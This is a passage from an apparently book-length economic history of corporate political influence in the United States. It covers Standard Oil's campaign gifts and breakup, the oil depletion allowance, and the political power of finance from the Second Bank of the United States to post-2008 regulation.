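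Standard Oil made its largest known gift in 1896, as part of a wider effort by business to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president. Bryan wanted to coin silver freely, which bankers and manufacturers thought would wreck the currency. Mark Hanna, who managed William McKinley's Republican campaign, asked companies for money according to their means. Croly's *Marcus Alonzo Hanna* (1912), a sympathetic biography, reports that Hanna levied about a quarter of 1% of capital on the banks and that most of them paid. Standard Oil gave $250,000, about 7% of the just under $3.5m that the Republican national committee collected. The previous Republican campaign had raised about $1.5m.

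The company also dealt with individual politicians. In February 1900 John Archbold, who ran Standard Oil from day to day, wrote to Senator Joseph Foraker of Ohio about an "objectionable bill" he hoped to see killed. He sent Foraker $15,000 in March and another $15,000 in April, with thanks for "the favorable outcome of affairs". According to American Heritage's *Hearst's Little Time Bomb*, an office boy smuggled Archbold's letters out to William Randolph Hearst's newspaper in the winter of 1904–05, and Hearst paid between $12,000 and $34,000 for them. Hearst, who wanted to be president, saved the letters until September 1908, when he read some of them aloud at a rally.

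Foraker said the money was for legal work unrelated to Congress. He lost his seat the next year. When Hearst published more letters in 1912, a reporter found that several had been typed on a machine newer than the dates on the letters. Hearst said he had retyped them so they would print clearly. The early letters to Foraker are more reliable evidence, because neither the sender nor Foraker denied the payments in 1908.

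In August 1912, Archbold gave the Senate another example, testifying that Standard Oil had given Theodore Roosevelt's campaign $100,000 in cash in September 1904 and that he had wanted Roosevelt to know and appreciate it (Asheville Times, 1912). According to United Press' *Archbold Testifies*, he said that the company refused a second contribution and that Roosevelt then persecuted it. Roosevelt, however, had ordered his campaign manager to return any such gift (letter to George B. Cortelyou, 1904), and he later wrote that Cortelyou had told him the company gave nothing (letter to George Rumsey Sheldon, 1908). In either version, the company got no protection from the government, which sued it in November 1906.

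### Tarbell, the states and the Tillman Act

The states went after Standard Oil before the federal government did. Between 1880 and 1911 there were 33 separate complaints against the company, by a count that Shughart cites. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court declared void the company's trust agreement, under which nine trustees held the shares of the member companies and ran them as one business. According to the federal government's later complaint, the trustees controlled 84 companies and responded to the ruling by moving their shares in 64 of them to the other 20. Ohio's attorney general sued again in 1897. Two years later the owners put everything into the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, a holding company beyond the reach of Ohio's courts.

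Tarbell's articles, which *McClure's* magazine ran from 1902 to 1904, helped turn a regional quarrel into a national one. She had personal reasons to dislike Standard Oil. She believed Rockefeller's railroad tank cars had ruined her father's barrel business, and her brother, the treasurer of a rival, Pure Oil, supplied her with information. Shughart thinks this taints the case against Standard Oil. Her brother's role does show that competitors helped drive the case, but much of her evidence came from court records and sworn testimony that anyone could check. Leccese, in *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Rise of Corporate Public Relations*, describes the company's failed attempts to win back the public between 1902 and 1908.

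The first federal limit on corporate campaign money dates from the same years. In 1905 a New York inquiry found that life insurance companies had been giving their policyholders' money to Republican campaigns. The Commoner's *How The Banks Filled Hanna's War Chest In 1896* (1906) accused bank directors of doing the same with their depositors' funds. Bryan, who lost the 1896 election, owned the paper, so it had a motive to make the charge, but its account of the levy on banks largely agrees with Croly's. In January 1907 Congress passed the Tillman Act, which banned corporations from contributing to federal campaigns.

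The Tillman Act of 1907 would have stopped gifts like the one Standard Oil made in 1896. It did not stop a company from paying a senator as its lawyer, as Standard Oil's John Archbold had paid Joseph Foraker. Shareholders and executives could still give their own money, and Congress created no agency to enforce the ban.

### The 1911 breakup

The federal case rested on the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlawed monopolisation and combinations in restraint of trade. The case record ran to about 12,000 printed pages. In May 1911 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which split into 34 companies.

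Standard Oil's owners did very well out of the breakup. Rockefeller was worth about $300m in 1911 and more than $900m at the end of 1913. He lost no property, because the New Jersey company handed its shares in the other companies to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of its stake in each of the others. Many of the new companies sold in different regions, so they did not compete much at first.

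That explains why he did not become poorer, but not why his fortune tripled. Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues (2004) tested several explanations in *Titan Agonistes* and rejected them all. One was that the company had issued no annual reports, and investors paid more once they could see what they were buying. Another was the growing demand for gasoline, whose price rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913. Important events in the case also had no statistically significant effect on the share price, which is odd if investors expected the breakup to help or hurt.

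One explanation they did not test is that separation made the companies better run. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had found a process that got more than twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude. Headquarters had called building it at full scale "foolhardy", and Burton went ahead only once the company was independent. The other companies later copied him.

Standard Oil's monopoly was already weakening before the ruling. New fields in Texas had produced rivals such as Gulf and Texaco, its share of refining had fallen below 70%, and substitution was reducing its monopoly profits. The ruling broke up the one company that could negotiate, lobby and pay retainers for most of the industry. Neither substitution nor legal restraint took away the fortune those profits had built.

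### How the depletion allowance worked

The oil industry's most durable privilege came fifteen years later, and few people outside the industry noticed. An oil well runs out, so it is reasonable to let its owner deduct the cost as the oil is used up. The ordinary method, cost depletion, spreads the owner's investment over the oil he expects to produce, and the deductions stop once he has deducted the full cost.

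Congress allowed cost depletion in 1913. In 1918 it let producers who found oil base the deduction on the value of the discovery, which could be far more than they had spent. But nobody could agree on how to value oil underground, and in 1926 Congress replaced this with percentage depletion, a flat deduction of 27.5% of a property's gross income, up to half its net income, according to the *Timeline History of Natural Gas and Oil Tax Provisions* (2009) from IPAA, the lobby for independent producers. The new deduction did not depend on cost and lasted as long as the well produced.

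Suppose a company spends $500,000 on an oilfield that will produce evenly for ten years. Each year it sells $1m of oil and has $400,000 of running costs, leaving $600,000 before depletion. The table applies each rule to that field, with a 50% tax rate throughout so that the results are comparable.

| Rule | Yearly deduction | Taxable income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost depletion | $50,000 | $550,000 | $275,000 |
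| Percentage depletion at 27.5% (1926–69) | $275,000 | $325,000 | $162,500 |
| Percentage depletion at 22% (1970–74) | $220,000 | $380,000 | $190,000 |
| Percentage depletion at 15% (independents today) | $150,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 |

At 27.5% the company saves $112,500 a year. Over ten years it deducts $2.75m for a field that cost $500,000. If its running costs were $600,000 a year, the limit of half its net income would cap the deduction at $200,000. In practice the advantage was larger than the table shows, because producers could also deduct most of their drilling costs immediately.

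The allowance was worth more to rich individuals, who faced higher tax rates. In the late 1940s, someone in an 80% bracket would have saved $180,000 a year on the same field. Bob Hope and Bing Crosby both invested in Texas oil.

Shulman (2011), in *The Making of a Tax Break*, traces the allowance to genuine arguments among geologists, engineers and tax officials about how to tax a mineral that runs out, rather than to oil lobbying alone. Tax Notes' *When drafting tax laws, what should lawmakers emphasize* quotes his view that people at the time saw the 1926 change as a cure for abuse. But Congress's own tax staff called the 27.5% rate arbitrary and said Congress had made the change "on insufficient data", in a study quoted in Earth Track's *Joint Committee on Taxation was already flagging oil and gas subsidies*.

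### Why it lasted half a century

President Truman asked Congress to cut the allowance in 1950, but Congress left it at 27.5%. The rate did not change under any of the seven presidents from Coolidge to Johnson. Shulman suggests that interest-group politics may explain why the allowance lasted, even if not how it began.

The producers were concentrated in a few states, where they mattered a great deal. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana together had six senators, regardless of their share of the country's taxpayers. Private landowners held much of the oil, and the depletion allowance applied to their royalties too, so it benefited farmers and ranchers as well as oil companies. A Texas senator who voted to cut it would have annoyed many of his own voters, while almost nobody in Ohio would have minded their senator voting to keep it, because the cost to each taxpayer was tiny and never appeared on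 a bill.

Those states also kept re-electing the same people, and Congress gave power to long-serving members. Sam Rayburn of Texas was Speaker of the House for most of the period from 1940 to 1961. According to the historian Julian Zelizer, whose work Shulman cites, during the Second World War Rayburn and Robert Doughton, the chairman of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, gave Democrats seats on the committee only if they supported the party line on issues such as the depletion allowance. In the Senate, Robert Kerr of Oklahoma, a member of the Finance Committee, owned much of the oil company Kerr-McGee. Russell Long of Louisiana chaired that committee from 1966.

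Because the allowance's defenders controlled the committees, they often did not have to win a vote on it. Tax bills usually reached the House floor under a rule that barred amendments, so members who disliked the allowance could not vote against it separately. The Senate allowed amendments, and Paul Douglas of Illinois tried repeatedly in the 1950s and 1960s to cut the allowance for large producers, but lost.

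Campaign money helped the oil industry defend the depletion allowance. The Tillman Act banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns, but it was little obstacle to independent oilmen, who often owned their companies outright and could write personal cheques. In 1940 Lyndon Johnson, then a young Texas congressman, steered money from the state's oilmen and contractors to Democrats in close House races. It is hard to say how much difference the money made, because most of the legislators who defended the allowance came from oil states and would probably have defended it anyway.

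The industry's defenders also had respectable arguments. They said that the allowance paid for exploration, and that repeal would fall hardest on the independents who did most of the drilling. A U.S. Treasury paper listed both claims under "Slogans" and found only a trivial kernel of truth in the first. Congress also extended percentage depletion to other minerals, from metals to sand and gravel by 1954, so anyone who attacked the principle then had to fight the mining companies too.

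### Limits on production and imports

The tax break was worth more when the price of oil was high, and from the 1930s the states helped to keep the price high. American law gave oil to whoever pumped it, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so each owner had to pump fast or lose it. After drillers found the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price there fell to about 10 cents a barrel. The Texas Railroad Commission, which the state had set up in 1891 to regulate the railroads, began to limit how much each well could produce. The governor sent in the National Guard in 1931 to enforce the limits, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate trade in oil pumped above them.

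These limits reduced waste, since pumping too fast damages a field. They also worked as a cartel. Each month the commission estimated how much Texas oil buyers would take at about the current price, and set output to match. Standard Oil had needed secret contracts to control supply, but elected officials did this publicly for the Texas producers.

Cheap oil from the Middle East and Venezuela threatened the arrangement, because Texas could not limit production there. In 1959 President Eisenhower imposed import quotas on grounds of national security. From 1962 imports into most of the country could not exceed about 12% of domestic production. Even refiners far inland that used no foreign oil received import rights, which they could trade to coastal refiners for domestic crude. The rights were worth more than a dollar a barrel, which gave many refiners a stake in the quotas.

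A cabinet task force estimated in 1970 that the import quotas had cost American consumers about $5bn the previous year. It recommended replacing them with a tariff, but President Nixon declined. He dropped the quotas in April 1973. By then American production had peaked, Texas wells were running at full capacity and fuel was short, so the producers had little need of the quotas.

### The cut of 1969 and the repeal of 1975

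The public finally noticed the depletion allowance amid wider anger about taxes. In January 1969 the outgoing Treasury secretary told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax in 1966. Congress cut the allowance to 22% in that year's tax reform.

The oil embargo of 1973–74 did much more damage to the case for percentage depletion, the oil producers' tax break. Oil prices roughly quadrupled, drivers queued for petrol, and the oil companies reported record profits, which made it very hard to argue that they needed the tax break to keep drilling. The 1974 elections brought dozens of new Democrats into the House, and early in 1975 House Democrats forced a floor vote on repeal. Congress then abolished percentage depletion for the large integrated companies, which refine and sell oil as well as produce it.

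Independent producers and royalty owners kept the percentage depletion allowance. The rate fell by stages to 15%, and today the allowance applies to a producer's first 1,000 barrels a day, so an independent that pumps 10,000 can use it on a tenth of its output. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Gas Tax Preferences*, the deduction can now equal all of a property's net income, though not more than 65% of the producer's total taxable income. Small producers still defend it. After the 2020 election, NSWA, an association of owners of low-output wells, warned in *Percentage Depletion* that President-elect Biden's plan to end fossil fuel subsidies would hurt many small businesses, and the allowance remained in place throughout his presidency.

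### Why the monopoly lost and the tax break lasted

Standard Oil was an easy target because it had a famous owner, a single headquarters full of incriminating letters, and rivals and suppliers with a grievance. The Sherman Act was already law, so once a president wanted to act, the government could go to court without going to Congress first.

The depletion allowance had none of these weaknesses. It was legal, so prosecutors could not attack it. It had no expiry date, so its opponents never had a scheduled renewal to fight, as Liverpool's merchants had with the East India Company's charter in 1813. Only Congress could remove it, and its supporters controlled the committees that had to approve any change. Because it did little visible harm to any rival industry, voter backlash was almost the only check left, and it took a national fuel crisis to provoke one.

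The oil producers' success is a problem for the idea that one dominant firm should have more political power than a scattered industry. Thousands of producers managed to organise despite their number because state governments did much of the organising for them and because they all wanted the same thing, as the dozen creditors of the nawab of Arcot had. Being numerous also made them more sympathetic. In 1975 Congress took the depletion allowance away from Exxon, the largest of the companies that had come out of the 1911 breakup, and left it with the independent producers.

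## Finance in the United States, from the money trust to after the 2008 crisis

Unlike the oil producers' tax break, the charter of the Second Bank of the United States had an expiry date. Congress granted it in 1816 for twenty years, and the bank became by far the largest corporation in the country. It held the federal government's deposits and made about 20% of the country's bank loans (Davies 2008, *The “Monster” of Chestnut Street*). Its president, Nicholas Biddle, paid retainers to politicians such as Senator Daniel Webster. On the advice of Webster and Henry Clay, he asked Congress in 1832 to renew the charter, four years early and just before a presidential election. Both houses passed the bill, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the bank's supporters did not have the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

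In his veto message, Jackson argued that a bank whose privileges Congress regularly renewed would seldom need to use its influence, but that anyone who tried to stop a renewal would feel it. Biddle soon proved him right. After Jackson won re-election and moved the government's deposits to state banks, Biddle cut lending sharply, hoping the hardship would force Jackson to relent. Businesses failed and workers lost their jobs, but the public blamed Biddle, and the House voted against a new charter in April 1834, according to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*. Jackson also had help from state banks, which resented Biddle's control over their lending, and from Wall Street bankers, who wanted the federal deposits. Because the charter expired in 1836 anyway, he needed only enough votes in one house to sustain his veto, not a new law from the Congress that had just passed the renewal.

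### Morgan and the panic of 1907

For the next 77 years the United States had no central bank, so in a panic the banks had to rescue each other. In October 1907 speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors then ran on the Knickerbocker Trust, one of New York's largest trust companies, and it closed on 22 October. Trust companies did much the same business as banks but kept less cash in reserve.

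J. P. Morgan, who had reorganised many of the bankrupt railroads in the 1890s, took charge at the age of 70. He sent assistants to examine the books of the troubled trusts and decided which to save. George Cortelyou, Theodore Roosevelt's Treasury secretary and former campaign manager, deposited $25m of government money in New York's banks but left Morgan to organise the rescue. On 24 October Morgan raised about $24m from other bankers in a few minutes to keep the stock exchange open. Early in November he locked the trust company presidents in his library until they agreed to lend $25m to the weaker trusts.

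Morgan's rescue also benefited one of his own companies. A large brokerage firm that had borrowed heavily against shares in the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company was close to failing. Morgan arranged for US Steel, which he had formed in 1901, to buy the shares for about $45m, paid mostly in bonds. Two of US Steel's leaders went to see Roosevelt before the stock market opened on 4 November, and he told them he would not object. His government was suing Standard Oil at the time, but he let the largest steel company buy a competitor because he feared a crash.

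Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thinks nobody else could have stopped the panic. In *Testimony submitted to the House Committee on Financial Services* (2009), he points out that no government body was strong enough to counterbalance the bankers.

### The Pujo inquiry

Many Americans suspected that men who could stop a panic could also start one. In 1912 the House set up a committee under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana to investigate the "money trust", the small group of New York bankers who, critics said, controlled the country's credit. The committee's lawyer, Samuel Untermyer, counted interlocking directorships, in which one person or several partners in the same firm sit on the boards of different companies. The table gives the committee's count for five institutions: J. P. Morgan & Co., First National Bank, National City Bank, Bankers Trust and Guaranty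 Trust.

| Type of company | Companies | Seats held by the five institutions' partners and directors |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 |
| Insurance companies | 10 | 30 |
| Transport systems | 32 | 105 |
| Manufacturing and trading companies | 24 | 63 |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 |
| Total | 112 | 341 |

The 112 companies had combined resources of about $22bn, when US GDP was roughly $39bn a year. That comparison exaggerates the bankers' power because it compares total assets with one year's income, and it counts everything a company owned even if the bankers had only one seat on its board.

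The board seats were still valuable. The economist J. Bradford DeLong later estimated that having a Morgan partner on the board raised the value of a company's shares by about 30%. Some of the gain probably came from closer oversight of managers, and some may have come from weaker competition between companies that shared a banker, which would have cost their customers money.

### The Federal Reserve Act of 1913

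Leading bankers also wanted a central bank. In 1910 Senator Nelson Aldrich and a few of them met in secret on Jekyll Island, Georgia, to draft a plan for one that bankers would largely control. The Democrats won the 1912 elections and rewrote the plan. The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 led to twelve regional reserve banks. The commercial banks that joined the system owned these reserve banks and elected six of the nine directors at each. But President Woodrow Wilson refused to give bankers seats on the Washington board that supervised the twelve, and he and his successors appointed its members.

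The bankers got a lender that could supply cash in a panic, and the government no longer had to rely on Morgan. His circle did not lose its influence at once, since Benjamin Strong, the first head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had examined the trusts' books for Morgan in 1907. In 1914 the Clayton Act restricted the kind of interlocking directorships that Untermyer had counted.

Congress gave the reserve banks twenty-year charters, the same term as the Second Bank's. In 1927 it extended them indefinitely, according to the Richmond Fed. Without the extension, the charters would have come up for renewal in about 1934, just after thousands of banks had failed.

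### The Banking Act of 1933

In the 1920s the big banks sold shares and bonds to the public through their own affiliates. After the crash of 1929, about 9,000 banks failed in four years. In 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, the lawyer for a Senate inquiry, revealed that Morgan's partners had paid no income tax for 1931 and 1932. Their firm had also offered shares well below the market price to a list of favoured people, including former president Calvin Coolidge. Oakes Ames had sold Crédit Mobilier shares to congressmen in much the same way in 1867.

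The Banking Act of June 1933, often called Glass-Steagall, gave banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. It also created federal deposit insurance and limited the interest banks could pay. Morgan's firm kept its deposit business, and in 1935 several partners left to found an investment bank, Morgan Stanley.

Voters' anger made the Banking Act of 1933 possible, but rivalries between bankers helped shape it. Small-town banks wanted deposit insurance, which the big city banks opposed because they would have to pay for weaker competitors. The head of Chase, which had close ties to the Rockefellers, publicly supported separating commercial from investment banking, and Morgan's firm had more to lose from that than Chase.

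### Why finance was weak until the 1970s

From 1945 to around 1980, finance was just "one industry among many", according to *What the IMF Would Tell the United States If It Could* (2009), a post on The Baseline Scenario, the blog Johnson co-founded. Finance produced about 2.8% of GDP in 1950. Johnson reports that average pay in finance stayed between 99% and 108% of the private-industry average from 1948 to 1982.

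Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, used a century of census and industry data to compare finance with the rest of the nonfarm private sector. From 1909 to 1933, finance workers earned over 50% more on average, and the share with more than a high school education was 17 percentage points higher. The pay gap had almost disappeared by 1980. Philippon and Reshef attribute much of the change to the financial rules of the 1930s, which left skilled people less room to invent and sell new products.

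The rules also divided the industry. Many states limited how many branches a bank could open, so the country had some 14,000 banks, most of them small and local. Commercial banks, securities firms, insurers and savings institutions each had a separate market and lobbied to keep the others out. Small banks defended the branching limits that protected them from large ones. The economists Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found that states with stronger small banks lifted these limits later. Finance therefore had plenty of local political influence in these decades, but financial firms used much of it against each other.

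### How finance grew again

In the 1970s inflation made the old limits on interest rates a problem for banks, because savers could earn more in funds that the limits did not cover. Congress phased the limits out in the 1980s, and the states gradually lifted their restrictions on bank branches. Meanwhile, securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them as bonds, let banks earn fees on loans they no longer had to keep. Household debt grew from 48% of GDP in 1980 to 99% in 2007, mostly because of mortgages.

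Finance grew from 4.8% of GDP in 1980 to 7.6% in 2006 and has since stayed at about 7%, according to *The Evolution of Financial Services in the United States* (Greenwood, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025). Official figures for finance and insurance are slightly higher, at 7.9% in 2025 and a record 8% in 2020 (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

In the 1970s and early 1980s, finance never earned more than 16% of domestic corporate profits, according to Johnson's figures, quoted in Common Dreams (2009). Its share was between 21% and 30% in the 1990s and reached 41% in the 2000s. The 41% overstates the change a little because the 2001 recession had cut other companies' profits.

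Some of the money went to employees. By 2006 people in finance earned about 50% more than people with similar education elsewhere, and chief executives in finance earned 250% more than other chief executives. Philippon and Reshef calculate that riskier earnings explain about half of the rise in the average gap. In an earlier version of the study, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they estimated that rents accounted for 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and other industries.

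### The laws of 1999 and 2000

The separation of commercial and investment banking ended gradually. In 1987 the Federal Reserve began letting banks' affiliates earn a small part of their revenue from underwriting securities, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25%. Securities firms and insurers had long opposed ending the separation completely because doing so would bring banks into their markets, but by the late 1990s many wanted to merge with banks.

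In 1998 Citicorp, a bank, merged with Travelers, an insurer that also owned an investment bank. Existing law let the new company, Citigroup, keep all its businesses for only a few years. In November 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which passed 90 to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House, made such combinations legal. Robert Rubin, who had been Treasury secretary until that July, had joined Citigroup a few weeks before the act became law.

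The other law concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else. A credit default swap, for example, pays its buyer if a borrower defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that regulated futures, asked whether it should also regulate derivatives that firms traded privately. Rubin and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, objected, and Congress temporarily blocked her agency from acting. In December 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation in a law attached to a large spending bill.

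The 2000 law probably contributed more to the 2008 crisis than the 1999 one. By 2008 the insurer AIG had used credit default swaps to insure more than $500bn of securities, and the government committed nearly $200bn to rescue it. Keeping commercial and investment banking apart would not have saved Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers, which were investment banks without a large deposit business.

### Lenders that lobbied

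Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, tested whether lenders that lobbied behaved differently from those that did not. Since 1996 companies have had to report which issues they lobby on and how much they spend. Igan and colleagues searched these reports for lobbying on mortgage lending and securitisation, then matched them with the loans that almost 9,000 lenders made in 378 metropolitan areas. The lenders they matched had spent roughly half a billion dollars on these issues between 1999 and 2006.

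Lenders that lobbied made riskier loans. The average mortgage was 1.97 times the borrower's income, and lenders that lobbied lent an extra 0.15 times income, after allowing for local conditions and the lender's size and type of business. For a household earning $60,000, that is $9,000 more debt. Lenders that lobbied only on unrelated financial issues did not lend more. When a state passed a law against predatory lending, the lenders that spent the most on lobbying tightened their standards more than the others, so they had probably been taking risks that such laws ruled out.

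Areas where lobbying lenders had expanded faster than their competitors had more late mortgage payments in 2008. After adjusting for the market, lobbying lenders' shares did 37 percentage points worse than other lenders' shares in the month Lehman Brothers collapsed, and 27 points better in the month the government announced its bank bailout. Lobbying lenders were also about seven percentage points more likely to receive bailout money, which went to fewer than 1% of all lenders.

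These results do not prove that lobbying caused the risky lending. Igan and colleagues warn that lenders that like risk may have the most reason to lobby. The bailout result is weaker still, because the government was trying to save large banks, and large banks lobby more. Among the lenders that lobbied, spending more made little difference to how much bailout money they got.

Igan and colleagues also point out that 93% of the bills that would have tightened lending rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law. Only about one in twenty bills of any kind becomes law, so these bills did no worse than the rest, and their failure doesn't by itself show that the lobbying worked.

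### How Congress voted in 2008

On 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, the House rejected a bill that would have let the Treasury spend up to $700bn on rescuing the financial system. The vote was 228 to 205, and share prices plunged. Four days later the House voted 263 to 171 for a revised bill that added tax breaks and more deposit insurance.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2008), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, compared votes on the bailout with the money each member had received from finance, insurance and real estate since 1993. A member with one standard deviation more in contributions (measured on a log scale) was 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the bailout. The estimate stayed about the same when they controlled for the member's ideology, seniority and seat on the Financial Services Committee, and how many people in the district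 worked in finance.

Members who switched from no to yes on the bill between the two votes had also received more of this money than those who voted no both times. The pattern held for Democrats, but among Republicans only the number of finance workers in the district predicted a switch.

Mian and colleagues studied a single crisis, so they could not compare each member's votes over time, as Ansolabehere and colleagues had done. The industry may therefore have given to members who already agreed with it. The study averaged contributions over many years, so they look more like support for long-standing allies than payment for one vote.

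Voters had a comparable effect on a different bill, which Congress passed in July 2008 to help homeowners refinance mortgages they could not pay. Among Republicans, a one-standard-deviation increase in a district's mortgage defaults made its member 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and contributions from finance made no difference. Members responded mainly to defaults among voters of their own party, and about twice as strongly in very close races. Strongly conservative members responded less to voters on this bill and less to donors on the bailout.

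### Was there a "quiet coup"?

"The Quiet Coup", a 2009 article in The Atlantic by Simon Johnson and James Kwak, compares the United States with countries such as Indonesia and Russia, where a business elite takes large risks because it expects the government to cover its losses. It argues that American bankers at the height of their power "did not have to buy favors", because officials already believed that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country.

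Johnson points to several ways that belief could have spread. Rubin and Henry Paulson both ran Goldman Sachs before they ran the Treasury. Finance professors took jobs and consulting work at financial firms. Large profits also made bankers look like experts. In 2006 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor at the Federal Reserve, praised the banks' progress in managing risk.

But officials might have held the same beliefs without Wall Street's help. Congress also deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the large airlines and the trucking companies opposed it. Many economists in both parties had come to think that regulation protected companies from competition, and the same belief may explain banking deregulation. The capture by persuasion that Johnson describes is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. The best evidence for his account is that Congress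 stopped Born's agency before it could finish examining the question.

Another explanation is that voters wanted easier credit. *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) examines House votes on housing laws from 2002 to 2007. Contributions from mortgage companies increasingly predicted how members voted, but so did the share of subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) in their districts. The paper finds no such pattern for contributions from the rest of the financial industry, and concludes that both lenders and borrowers influenced policy. Subprime borrowers are unlikely to have had much influence on the derivatives law of 2000, which few voters would have heard of.

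"Coup" is too strong for what happened before 2008. Finance won most easily on technical subjects that voters ignored, or when voters or other industries wanted the same thing. In the 1999 case, the bankers' old rivals had changed sides. Shared beliefs are less able to explain the rescue, since people who trusted markets should have been willing to let the banks fail, as many conservative House members were. Most officials supported the rescue because they feared what would happen without it.

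### What the crisis changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was the largest change to financial regulation since the 1930s. It set up a consumer protection bureau, moved much derivatives trading into supervised clearing houses, and limited banks' trading with their own money. Banks with more than $50bn of assets faced stricter supervision and regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The Act also let the government take over and wind down a large financial company whose failure would threaten the economy.

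Congress did not shrink the largest banks. Johnson suggested limiting them to roughly $100bn of assets, since the government seemed willing to let a firm of that size go bankrupt. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have capped the size of the biggest banks. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $1.6 trillion in 2007, or about 11% of that year's GDP, to $3.9 trillion in 2023, or 14%.

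The industry then won changes to the Act one at a time. In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of a rule that would have required banks to move some derivatives trading out of the units that held insured deposits. The New York Times had reported that Citigroup's suggestions made up more than 70 of the 85 lines of an earlier version of the repeal. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50bn to $250bn, with votes from both parties. In 2025 it cut the consumer bureau's maximum funding by nearly half.

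In March 2023, less than five years after the 2018 change, Silicon Valley Bank failed with $209bn of assets. Its chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold. Regulators protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and did the same at Signature Bank, which had $110bn of assets. Johnson's estimate of $100bn turned out to be a better guide to what governments would let fail than the $250bn threshold Congress chose. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser supervision after 2018.

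The requirement for more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, has lasted better than the other reforms. The largest banks' common equity rose from about 5.5% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% a decade later. As of 2026 the eight largest US banking groups must have at least 8%, made up of a 4.5% minimum, a buffer of at least 2.5% that depends on stress tests, and a surcharge of at least 1% for their importance to the financial system.

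These rules are also under pressure. In 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, and the banks responded by running television advertisements and threatening to sue. The proposal never took effect, and regulators turned to milder plans. In April 2026 they loosened a separate capital rule that does not adjust for how risky a bank's assets are. The main deposit-taking bank in a large banking group used to need capital equal to 6% of its total assets and commitments, and now needs at most 4%. For a bank with $1 trillion of these, the minimum fell from $60bn to at most $40bn, though other rules may still require more.

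Stricter rules for banks have moved some lending to other lenders. Nonbank lenders held 40% of home mortgages in 2007 and 65% in 2023, according to Conversable Economist's *The US Financial Services Industry* (2025). Banks now have more rivals within finance, including private lending funds and the cryptocurrency companies that paid for some of the largest super PACs in 2024.

### Being too important to fail

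Even a government that dislikes a bank has a strong reason to save it if its collapse would leave companies unable to pay their staff and other banks without the money they lent it. Such a bank does not have to persuade anyone, unlike a company that wants a tax break, which legislators can refuse with little harm to the country. George W. Bush's administration began the bank rescue in 2008 and Barack Obama's continued it.

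Lenders charge a bank less interest when they expect it to be rescued. If a bank owes $1 trillion and this expectation lowers its interest rate by half a percentage point, it saves $5bn a year, even in years when nothing goes wrong. By Igan and colleagues' figures, the entire finance, insurance and real estate sector spent less than $300m a year on lobbying in 1999–2006. Limits on campaign money would not remove the bank's saving, because the money doesn't come from a politician.

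The size of the subsidy is uncertain and changes over time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2014 that large banks had borrowed more cheaply than small ones during the crisis, but that the advantage had since shrunk or reversed. Investors seem to have believed at least some of the promises to let large banks fail.

A bank's importance also gives it political influence after the rescue. Zingales notes that at the peak of the crisis, Citigroup's job offers to officials were not very credible because the bank might not have survived, while officials could rely on offers from JPMorgan Chase. A government guarantee therefore makes a bank's promises more believable to officials as well as to lenders.

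Biddle's case shows one limit to this kind of power, because the public turned against him when he cut lending on purpose. In 2008, bankers could say that they too were victims of a panic, and the threat to the economy was real whether or not anyone wanted to use it.

A government that has to save a company can still demand something in return. In 1773 the East India Company had to accept the state's authority over its territories in exchange for a loan. In 2009 the US government forced out the head of General Motors before lending the company more money. It demanded less of most of the big banks. The shares it took in them mostly carried no votes, and most of the people who had taken the risks, including many executives, kept their jobs. The Treasury eventually got back more than it had invested in the banks, so the rescue cost taxpayers less than critics expected.

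The government can preserve a failing bank's deposits, payments and loans, which the economy needs, without protecting its owners. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, its customers could use their money the next working day, while its shareholders lost their investment and its chief executive lost his job. To do the same with a company as large as Lehman Brothers, the government would have to use its power under the Dodd-Frank Act to wind down failing financial companies, which it has never tried.

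## Oil revenue and governments since the 1970s

In the 1970s the governments of most oil-exporting countries outside the West seized the foreign companies that pumped their oil, or made them give up nearly all the profit. Texas producers had to persuade legislators to keep their tax break, but in Kuwait and Libya the officials who made the rules now also collected the oil profits. These countries are the best evidence of what happens when a government no longer needs to tax its citizens.

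### How a rentier state works

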